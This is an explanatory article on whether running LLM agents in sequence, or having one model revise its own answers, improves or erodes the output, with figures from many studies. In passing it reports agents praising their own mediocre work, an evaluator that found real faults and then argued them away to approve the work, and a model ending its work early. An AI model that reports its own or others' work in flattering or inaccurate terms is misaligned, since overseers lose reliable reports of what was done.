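# Do more LLM agents in sequence improve the output, or does repeated refinement erode earlier work?

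## What a sequence of agents is and how to tell whether a stage helped

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. An agent is an LLM with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a way to run code or search the web. Many systems now run several agents in a sequence, or chain, where each agent starts from the previous one's output. The agents may all use the same model and differ only in their instructions.

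The idea of running agents in sequence comes from workplaces where editors check writers' work and reviewers check programmers' code, because a second reader often catches what the first one missed. But an agent that can change a piece of work can also damage it, and every extra agent adds expense and delay. To judge whether an agent was worth adding, a researcher needs to know what it fixed, what it broke, and what spending the same money another way would have achieved.

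### A small example

Suppose a shop wants a short program that adds up a customer's basket, takes five pounds off for a voucher and adds tax. One agent writes the program, which gives correct totals for ordinary baskets but crashes on an empty one. A second agent, told to review the code, suggests handling the empty basket and taking the voucher off after tax instead of before. The first suggestion is right, but the second is wrong because the shop's rules put the voucher first. A third agent makes both changes. The program no longer crashes, but it now overcharges everyone who has a voucher.

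The program here is the artefact, the thing the agents are working on. Each agent's turn is a stage, and when a single model revises its own answer, each round of revision is also a stage. The overcharging is a regression, which is something that worked before a stage but not after it.

A test suite with one test for the empty basket and one for the voucher would have exposed the mistake at once. Test suites, compilers, solvers and proof checkers are external checks, which means their judgement of the work does not come from the model.

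### The handover

The handover is what one stage passes to the next. It may be the artefact alone, a summary, or the whole transcript. In the example, an agent that received only the code and the two comments could not have detected that the voucher comment was wrong, because that required the shop's rules.

Handovers matter most in long coding jobs, which involve more text than fits in a model's context (the text it can read at one time). VentureBeat quoted the AI company Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic compared two ways to handle this. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A context reset starts a fresh agent with an empty context and a written handover, which has to contain everything the new agent needs. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, compaction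 was not enough, because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. The later Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and the engineer dropped the resets.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some loss at a handover. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set it out using the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Call the correct answer Y, everything a single agent has in front of it C, and the message it would pass on M. Since M is made from C alone, it cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

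I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So the best possible guess from the message is no better than the best one from the full context.

The argument applies to ideal readers, but models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-organised handover may then serve better than the full record. The inequality also stops applying once a later stage brings in information that was not in C, for example when a reviewer runs the program and sees it crash instead of only rereading the code.

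### Four kinds of sequence

Researchers use the language of agents and refinement for arrangements that differ a good deal. Four recur:

- Self-revision. One model answers, then goes back over its own answer one or more times.
- The role pipeline. Agents with different jobs, such as designer, programmer and tester, pass an artefact along in a fixed order.
- The shared transcript. Agents take turns adding to one discussion, and each reads everything already in it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, built a bare version in which up to eight agents speak in turn for several rounds and the agent that opened the discussion writes the final answer.
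- The growing artefact. New requests keep arriving, and each stage extends what the earlier ones built.

The line between a sequence of agents and other arrangements is not sharp. *SOEN-101* (2024), a study of agents that imitate software teams, separates ordered communication, where each agent addresses the next, from a pattern in which all agents write to a shared buffer, but some systems do both. Researchers also disagree about what counts as multi-agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classes self-revision as single-agent work because all the reasoning happens in one place.

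A result for one of these arrangements may not hold for another. In self-revision, the task stays the same and the model looks for its own mistakes. In a shared transcript, the text grows with every turn, so reading it is harder for later agents than for earlier ones. With a growing artefact, the requirements change as requests are added. A feature from the third request must still work after the twelfth, and an early design choice that did no harm at the time can make later work difficult.

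The effect of adding agents also depends on the kind of task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four team layouts across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. The results ranged from 80.8 per cent better than the single agent, on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, to 70 per cent worse, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. None of the four layouts is a simple chain, so the figures do not transfer directly to agents in sequence, but results that vary this much are a good reason not to generalise from one benchmark.

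### The simulated software companies of 2023

Much of the early enthusiasm for role pipelines came from two systems that copied the organisation of a software firm. One of them, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), follows the waterfall model, an older way of running software projects in which design, coding and testing come one after another. Agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester work in pairs, with one instructing and the other responding, until two successive modifications leave the code unchanged or they have talked for ten rounds. Only the agreed solution goes to the next phase. Qian and colleagues left out the conversation to avoid overloading later agents.

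*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) imitates office procedure more closely. A product manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, a project manager assigns tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer writes tests. To keep messages from changing a little with each retelling, as in the telephone game, the agents exchange documents and diagrams in set formats instead of chatting. The documents go into a common pool, and each agent takes what its role requires.

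Both teams reported large gains, including over each other's systems. Hong and colleagues had people rate programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) on seven tasks, and MetaGPT scored 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues used their own collection of software requests and found that 88 per cent of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41 per cent of MetaGPT's. The two comparisons don't settle which design was better, and their different tasks and scoring may explain the reversal.

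The MetaGPT study also added roles one at a time. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 for executability and left ten corrections for a human to make. All four roles in that test together scored 4.0 and left 2.5 corrections, and the cost rose from $0.915 to $1.385. These are averages over only two tasks, a very small sample.

*Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) still used a waterfall of requirements, design, implementation and testing, with formal handoffs. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares such workflows to an assembly line. It recommends them for draft, review and polish cycles, but advises developers to try the whole job with a single agent first.

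### What another stage might add, and what it might cost

People hope for several things from an extra stage. One is refinement, which makes a draft that already works clearer, faster or more complete. Another is redundancy. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent of errors get past both. But two agents running on the same model are likely to overlook the same things, and if their blind spots coincide completely, the second reviewer catches nothing new.

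Later stages could still help by correcting errors, but someone has to notice the errors first. The Anthropic engineer's account is discouraging about self-revision, because agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was easier to make strict, but it needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, it found real faults, argued that they did not matter, and approved the work.

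Hong and colleagues had a similar problem with the first version of MetaGPT, which relied on agents reading one another's code and missed errors. They then had the engineer agent write and run tests, with up to three retries. The share of problems solved on two standard coding benchmarks rose by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. That improvement came from an external check, not from the number of agents.

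These benefits come with a risk of regression, because a stage told to improve something will usually change something, whether or not the work needs it. The Anthropic engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds of design and criticism on web pages and found that later versions were generally better, but regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. This is one person's taste, and web design has no test suite to check it against, but it suggests keeping the earlier versions.

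### Comparing at equal cost

A sequence of agents uses more computation than a single agent making one attempt, and more computation often helps by itself. In a comparison of two systems, ChatDev, which uses a sequence of agents, used about 22,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per program, and 88 per cent of its programs ran. GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent, used about 7,200 tokens per program, and 36 per cent of its programs ran.

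GPT-Engineer could therefore have made three attempts with the resources ChatDev used for one program. If each attempt had an independent 36 per cent chance of producing a program that runs, at least one of the three would run about 74 per cent of the time, and it could be found simply by trying to start each program. The true figure would probably be lower, since a model that fails at a request once tends to fail at it again. Even so, some unknown part of ChatDev's lead may come from using three times the resources.

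The remedy is to compare the sequence with an equal-budget baseline, a single agent allowed as much computation as the whole sequence uses. The comparison is unfair if that agent stops after one short attempt. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) insist that the agent should use its allowance in the best way available. They propose dividing the team's score by the baseline's, a ratio they call the collaboration gain.

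A chain of agents may appear less helpful when compared with a single agent that has the same number of thinking tokens, the ones a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Tran and Kiela made this comparison on questions that require combining several facts. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent got 39.0 per cent right with 500 thinking tokens and the chain got 37.6 per cent. With only 100 tokens, the single agent got 29.0 per cent and the chain 36.4 per cent, but Tran and Kiela give that result little weight because neither produced useful reasoning with so few tokens.

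Anthropic's comparison of a three-agent system with a solo agent had no control of this kind. The three-agent system built a game-making program with a playable game, while the game in the solo agent's version did not respond to input. But the three-agent system cost more than twenty times as much, and Anthropic did not give the solo agent twenty attempts to match that cost.

Whether a team and a single agent use equal resources depends on what one counts. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) explains that an agent rereads the request and everything that has happened since before each action, so reading soon costs more than writing. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching total tokens would have mostly counted duplicated prompts against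 the team, so they matched the tokens written, including hidden reasoning. That choice is defensible, but a team that writes as many tokens as a single agent can still cost far more to run.

Stated limits on reasoning can also mislead. Tran and Kiela noticed that Google's Gemini 2.5 models showed much less reasoning than their allowance permitted when working as a single agent, while chains with the same nominal allowance showed more because they made several calls.

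### Counting what each stage fixed and broke

Even a fair comparison of final scores doesn't show how much correct work a stage broke or how much wrong work it fixed. Suppose 100 programs enter a review stage, 60 of them correct, and 64 are correct afterwards. The reviewer may have repaired four and broken none, or repaired 20 and broken 16. In the second case, a developer with a reliable test suite could keep the old version wherever the new one failed and end up with 80 correct programs instead of 64. Two rates distinguish these cases. The keep rate is the share of correct work that a stage leaves correct, and the fix rate is the share of wrong work that it corrects.

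Unlike most early work, the ChatDev study reports scores for the programs produced when the chain is stopped after each stage. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholders left in the code, and executability is the share that compile and run. Overall quality is the product of these two scores and a measure of how closely the code's wording matches the request.

| Chain stops after | Completeness | Executability | Overall quality |
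|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.251 |
| Code completion | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.369 |
| Review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.372 |
| Testing | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.395 |

Qian and colleagues correctly point out that quality rises at every step. Completeness falls after review and again after testing, but the gain in executability more than makes up for the loss. Code completion fills in many placeholders, but slightly fewer programs run afterward. Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the study gives no margins of error for them. They are also averages over all the programs, so a five-point fall in completeness during review could mean that one program in twenty got worse, or that many more did while others improved.

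## One model revising its own answer

Self-revision is the simplest kind of sequence. Only the model that wrote the answer checks it, so any gain must come from that model noticing and fixing its own mistakes. Because many of the test questions have a known right answer, researchers can count how many answers each round fixed and how many it broke, which the averages for ChatDev did not show.

### Self-Refine

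*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method in which one model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and then rewrites it using that feedback. Each step has its own prompt. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times, or until the feedback indicates that no more work is needed. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

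Refinement works better when the feedback is specific. If a program uses a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N, a useful comment identifies the loop as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2. On one task, rewriting a text to reverse its opinion, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic comments and 0 with no comments.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model:

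| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Sentences using up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The maths score is the share of problems solved, while the dialogue score is the share of comparisons in which people, or GPT-4 in their place, preferred one reply to the other. The scores for the first and refined replies add up to 100, so the 49-point gain means that the refined reply was preferred about three times in four. The baseline is a single attempt by the same model, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

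The gain in maths was near zero because ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers was "everything looks good" 94 per cent of the time. A faulty step in an argument that reads well is much harder to spot than a missing word in a sentence. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Later rounds of revision usually improved the output less than the first. When the task was to write sentences containing required concepts, the average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two, and 49.7 after three. Revised acronyms sometimes got better in one respect and worse in another, so for that task the model scored its drafts on several qualities and used the scores to choose among them.

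### The case against unaided revision

Later the same year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked only at reasoning problems. They found that models struggled with intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision without outside feedback, and were sometimes less accurate afterward.

One of their tests used GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculated from these totals that GPT-4 must have broken between eight and 17 right answers. The net loss was eight, so it broke eight if it fixed none of its nine wrong answers and 17 if it fixed all nine.

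In another version of the test, Huang and colleagues used the known answers to make sure that GPT-4 revised only its wrong ones. The score rose to 195. Because GPT-4 could not change any right answers, it must have fixed four of the nine wrong ones. It could fix some of its mistakes when something else identified them.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found none showing that models could improve their answers on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Revision did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale extra training, or on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers divide into parts.

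### The two-rate model

The same simple arithmetic can account for both Self-Refine's gains and GPT-4's losses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked it out in full in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. It uses the keep rate, K, and the fix rate, F, which they call the confidence level and the critique score. The break rate, the share of right answers that a round turns wrong, is 1 − K.

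Let A be the share of answers that are right before a round. Answers that are right afterwards come from two places. Some were right and stayed right, and these make up K·A of the total. Others were wrong and got fixed, and as the wrong answers make up 1 − A, these add F·(1 − A). The new accuracy is therefore:

A_new = K·A + F·(1 − A) = (K − F)·A + F

At one particular accuracy, a round breaks exactly as many answers as it fixes, so the total does not move. This is the break-even accuracy, A*. Setting A_new equal to A in the equation above gives:

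A* = F / (1 − K + F)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows what happens at any other accuracy:

A_new − A* = (K − F)·(A − A*)

Each round multiplies the distance from break-even by K − F. After t rounds, starting from accuracy A₀, the result is:

A_t = A* + (K − F)^t · (A₀ − A*)

In practice K − F lies between 0 and 1, so accuracy moves closer to A* with each revision and settles there. It settles sooner when K − F is smaller. The starting accuracy affects the accuracy after each revision but not the value of A*.

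Suppose that in each round a model keeps 95 per cent of its right answers and fixes 20 per cent of its wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80 per cent, and each round moves the model's accuracy a quarter of the way towards that level. A model that starts at 60 per cent rises to 65 per cent after one round, 68.75 after two and about 75 after five. A model that starts at 90 per cent falls to 87.5 per cent after one round, 85.6 after two and about 82 after five. Yang and colleagues call the break-even accuracy, A*, an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it.

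If the model never breaks a right answer, K = 1 and the break-even accuracy is F/F, or 100 per cent, for any fix rate above zero. The share of wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − F each round, so a model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy and fixes a fifth of its errors each time reaches 68 per cent after one round, 74.4 after two and about 96 after ten. A model relying on its own judgement seldom keeps every right answer, but a loop with a reliable external check can come close.

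Reitich puts the break-even condition in a form that is useful for strong models. A round helps only if:

F > (1 − K) · A / (1 − A)

At 75 per cent accuracy, the fix rate has to be more than three times the break rate for revision to raise accuracy. At 95 per cent it has to be more than 19 times the break rate, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. A model at 95 per cent that breaks more than one right answer in 19 will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake. GPT-4 started close to this level, at 95.5 per cent, in the test by Huang and colleagues.

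### How well the model fits

Yang and colleagues measured K, F and the starting accuracy from a single round of revision, then used the formula to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets covering maths, code, general knowledge and reading. The predictions closely matched the results. When the researchers set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, accuracy still settled at the same level, and models with access to a perfect judge of right and wrong reached 100 per cent.

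Yang and colleagues judged the main match by plotting the two curves together, and their models are now old. The formula also assumes that each round sees only the latest answer, not the history that Self-Refine keeps, and that K and F stay the same from round to round. They checked the second assumption on their data, but F could fall elsewhere, because the first round fixes the easiest mistakes and leaves harder ones for the second.

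*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found that the information gained per revision fell to almost nothing after the first. This was true whether a model revised its own work, combined several of its answers or worked with a different model.

### Fixes and breaks across 29 models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) has the largest count so far of answers fixed and broken by revision. Zhang had 29 openly available models answer questions from GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations), then revise their answers once. Not every model was tested on all three datasets, so there were 82 combinations of model and dataset. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and nine of 26 on Corr2Cause.

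Zhang gives full counts for some of them. The break-even column below comes from putting those counts into the formula.

| Model and test | Right at first | Break rate | Fix rate | Break-even accuracy | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | 88.2% |
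| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | 87.6% |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger model broke a much smaller share of its right ones. But the smaller model gained 25.5 points while the larger model lost 1.1, because the smaller model started far below its break-even accuracy and the larger model started slightly above its own.

A better first prompt might have achieved much of the smaller model's gain without a second pass. Its first attempt scored only 17.4 per cent, but the same model got 86.2 per cent on the same test in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), which used different prompts and answer formats.

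The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang tested five revision instructions on 11 models using BoolQ, always starting from the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while instructions that pushed the model to change its answer added more new errors than corrections.

An obvious response is to revise only when it is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8 per cent without revision, 72.3 with revision every time and 86.0 with the classifier. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1 per cent, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't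 enough to confirm in every case that the classifier was trained and tested on separate questions.

### Whether the rates carry over to new tasks and stages

Reitich tested how far a developer can rely on a single measurement of K and F to decide where to add a stage. The tests mostly used small open models and computer-generated arithmetic problems. In the basic set-up, a model solves a problem again after seeing another model's worked solution.

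The rates at which models fixed wrong answers and broke right ones depended on the whole setup, not on the model alone. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its own 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its own 327 wrong answers and broke only 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent.

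Small changes to what a model reads can also shift the rates. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own short programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When it also received material from Mistral, it broke 100. The instructions, programs and tests were the same both times. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether the extra material would have helped repair them.

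Reitich tested whether the rates could predict accuracy by measuring them on two batches of arithmetic problems and forecasting accuracy on a third. With Mistral reading Llama's solutions, the forecast was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new batch had the same mix of easy and hard problems. When the new problems were all of one difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced it to 3.8 points.

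Real tasks rarely come with a difficulty label. On GSM8K, Reitich tried six features of the question's text, including its length and number of sentences, but they only weakly separated easy problems from hard ones. The rates were still good enough to identify a clearly harmful stage. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, the rates predicted a loss at every level of difficulty, and skipping that stage avoided an average loss of 20 points.

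Longer chains raise the question of whether the rates of separate stages can be combined. Suppose the first stage has fix rate F₁ and the second has keep rate K₂ and fix rate F₂. An answer that starts wrong can be fixed at once and then kept, or missed at first and fixed later, so its chance of ending up right should be:

F₁·K₂ + (1 − F₁)·F₂

This holds only if the second stage treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike, regardless of their history. Reitich tested this assumption with a chain in which Mistral solved a problem, solved it again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to verify and fix. Using one set of rates for all tasks overestimated the final accuracy by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and 10.7 points on the most complicated arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of task cut the errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. Each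 group had only 100 problems, so part of the remaining error may be chance, but it would be unwise to predict a whole chain's accuracy from tests of its parts.

### Newer models

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently reached the same break-even condition and tested it on seven models, some much stronger than Reitich's. Across three sets of questions, repeated revision raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and did not change o4-mini's. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and the other three models.

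Only the models with a break rate below 0.5 per cent avoided a loss. Liu and Meng describe this as a sharp boundary, but it rests on only seven models and cannot apply to every model. By their own condition, a model at 75 per cent accuracy with a break rate of 2 per cent would still gain if it fixed more than 6 per cent of its errors. The boundary makes more sense as a rough guide for models that already get nearly everything right.

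They also tried a prompt that told the model to verify its answer before changing anything. This cut GPT-4o-mini's break rate from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A break rate of 2 per cent can cause a loss of at most 2 points in a single round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds.

This kind of caution prevents new errors but does not fix existing ones. In the most extreme case in Zhang's data, a prompt told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model had 533 of 1,319 maths problems right before revision and the same 533 right afterwards, so its keep rate was 100% and its fix rate was zero. At those rates, more rounds would not have improved the score.

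Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on newer models, using number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition maths. GPT-4o's average score rose from 34 to 36, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 30 to 25, o3-mini's from 73 to 70 and DeepSeek-R1's from 69 to 61. DeepSeek-R1's worst result was on a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. On that puzzle, revision corrected 5 per cent of all its answers and changed 38 per cent from right to wrong.

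Wan and colleagues had more success with a different second step. The model restated the problem as a general template, listing the variables and constraints, instead of criticising its answer. It then solved the problem again with the template and its old answer in view. Average scores rose for all four models, to 54 for GPT-4o-mini and 72 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the tests are very small, and a single problem in the competition maths is worth more than 3 points. Solving the problem afresh may also explain part of the gain, since a wrong draft can pull a model back towards the same mistake.

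### Are the mistakes of stronger models harder to fix?

High accuracy makes revision riskier, even if a model still fixes the same share of its wrong answers and spoils the same share of its right ones. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that stronger models also fix a smaller share of their errors, which would increase the risk further. Under this "error depth hypothesis", a weaker model makes many arithmetic slips, which a second look can catch, while a stronger model's few mistakes come from misunderstanding the problem.

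Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to revise the answers they got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which initially got 94 per cent right, fixed 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7 per cent. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8 per cent of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29.1 per cent of its 148. When the models classified their own mistakes, calculation errors made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's.

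This is weak evidence. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Nobody checked the error types by hand, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not be a good judge of why it failed. The three models also revised different sets of problems. The ones DeepSeek got wrong may have been harder, so its low fix rate may not reflect a weaker ability to revise. Zhang's GSM8K figures show the opposite pattern, as the DeepSeek model that started at 79.5 per cent had a higher fix rate than the Llama model that started at 17.4 per cent.

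Li shows more clearly that spotting an error and fixing it are different abilities. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of its wrong answers but fixed 27 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10 per cent but fixed 29 per cent, apparently by solving some problems again without noticing a mistake. GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse when asked to point out the faulty step first, but DeepSeek's fixes rose from five to eight.

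*Reflection or Re-Generation?* separates the two abilities more directly. The researchers told each model whether its first answer to a multiple-choice question was right, without revealing the correct option. With four options, a model that guesses among the remaining three will correct a third of its wrong answers, so only a higher rate shows any skill at correction. The rate varied between models, so knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee finding the right one.

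### Training a model to revise

Most models learn to answer questions from scratch, which is a different task from revising an existing answer. In *From Stages to States*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both, using a method called ReState for questions about images. During training, the model starts with no reasoning, correct reasoning that it should preserve, or faulty reasoning that it should correct. It also practises on reasoning that it produced earlier in training, since it will have to revise its own drafts in use. The training aims to raise both K and F in the two-rate model.

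Yu and colleagues ran nine rounds of refinement with three models on their own collection of 10,000 questions. The first round raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points across the three models. Accuracy then levelled off, and the best round was 2.0 to 3.5 points above the starting point. The gain from the best round somewhat overstates what a user could expect, because someone with new questions would not know which round to choose.

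Training helped more than repetition for Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the three models. The model scored 77.8 per cent after ordinary training. Practice on the three kinds of starting point, together with the model's own earlier reasoning, raised this to 81.1 per cent with a single correction round. Allowing up to nine rounds added another 0.8 points.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* trains a model to correct mistakes while writing an answer, so that it needs no separate revision stage. First, the model learns to prefer a correct next step in a solution to an incorrect one. Then it starts from a partial solution whose latest step is wrong and learns to prefer flagging and replacing that step to continuing from it. A variant adds error explanations written by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

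All seven models in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* improved on both of the main maths tests, usually by about a point. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 55.7 to 59.1 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the added explanations. The newer Qwen3-8B rose only from 72.9 to 73.7. The newer models corrected themselves more often before the extra training, which may be why they gained less from it.

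## Revising a draft compared with starting again

A developer can use a second model call to revise the first answer or to have the model solve the problem again without seeing that answer. Independent sampling repeats the second approach several times and then chooses among the answers, often by majority vote. It is the main alternative to revision because both use extra computation on the same problem. Revision lets a model build on work it has already done, but a wrong draft may also mislead it.

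### What a wrong draft does to the next answer

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured how much a wrong draft misleads a model. They compared how often a model solves a problem from scratch with how often it solves the same problem when the prompt contains a failed attempt. They call the loss in accuracy contextual drag.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, the four-number puzzle that Wan and colleagues also used. GPT-5 and two Gemini models took only the maths tests because of the cost. The failed attempts were real ones from the three openly available models that did best on each task, so a model could be given its own draft or another model's. The researchers kept only problems that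 these three models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. They prompted each model to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give a solution. Each model tried each problem 16 times.

On maths, most of the openly available models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy after a wrong draft, and a few lost far more. A second wrong draft often lowered accuracy further. In the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78.5 per cent of the puzzles from scratch, 43.4 per cent after one wrong draft and 25.5 per cent after two. The strongest models lost little. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), GPT-5's score fell from 91.1 to 84.8 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4 per cent.

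The table gives results for six models on the same 21 HMMT problems. With so few problems, a different selection could shift the figures noticeably.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | Wrong draft, told it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 42.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% |
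| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 40.8% | 42.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction to check the draft did more harm than the draft itself. The model lost 38 points when given a draft with the instruction and 16 when given one without it, and the instruction accounts for more than half of the loss on each of the four maths sets. Perhaps the model approved wrong drafts and then adopted their answers, which the prompt allowed. The instruction did help Nemotron-32B on GPQA, where it raised the score from 39.4 to 49.4 per cent, but the model scored 66.8 per cent with no draft.

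### Knowing that the draft is wrong

To test whether the models were simply failing to notice the errors, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that labelled the draft incorrect several times and warned against copying its answer. With this prompt, the Nemotron models recovered most of the way to the scores they had achieved from scratch (last column of the table). GPT-OSS-20B recovered little, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than it had without the label.

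The main exception was MMLU-Redux, where five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. The questions are multiple choice, so the label also rules out one option. That cannot fully explain the result, because GPQA is also multiple choice and all six models scored lower there with the draft.

Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the responses in which the model had stated that the draft was wrong. In these, Nemotron-7B scored 72.1 per cent on the HMMT problems, better than when it started from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 33.9 per cent. This selection favours the model's better responses, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's low score more striking.

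Researchers can use the Game of 24 to see what the models take from a draft. Each attempt uses all four numbers once and can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

If the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, a wrong draft might be 8 + 8 + 3 + 3, which makes 22. Changing one plus sign to a multiplication sign gives 8 + 8 + 3 × 3, which makes 25. A correct solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), is structured quite differently, so a model that stays close to the draft will not find it.

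When models saw a wrong draft, their new attempts were closer to that draft than the attempts they made from scratch were. This was still true when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when Cheng and colleagues removed a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In one, the model rewrote the draft and then solved the problem with access to the new version. In the other, it wrote a plan without access to the draft, kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan, and then solved the problem.

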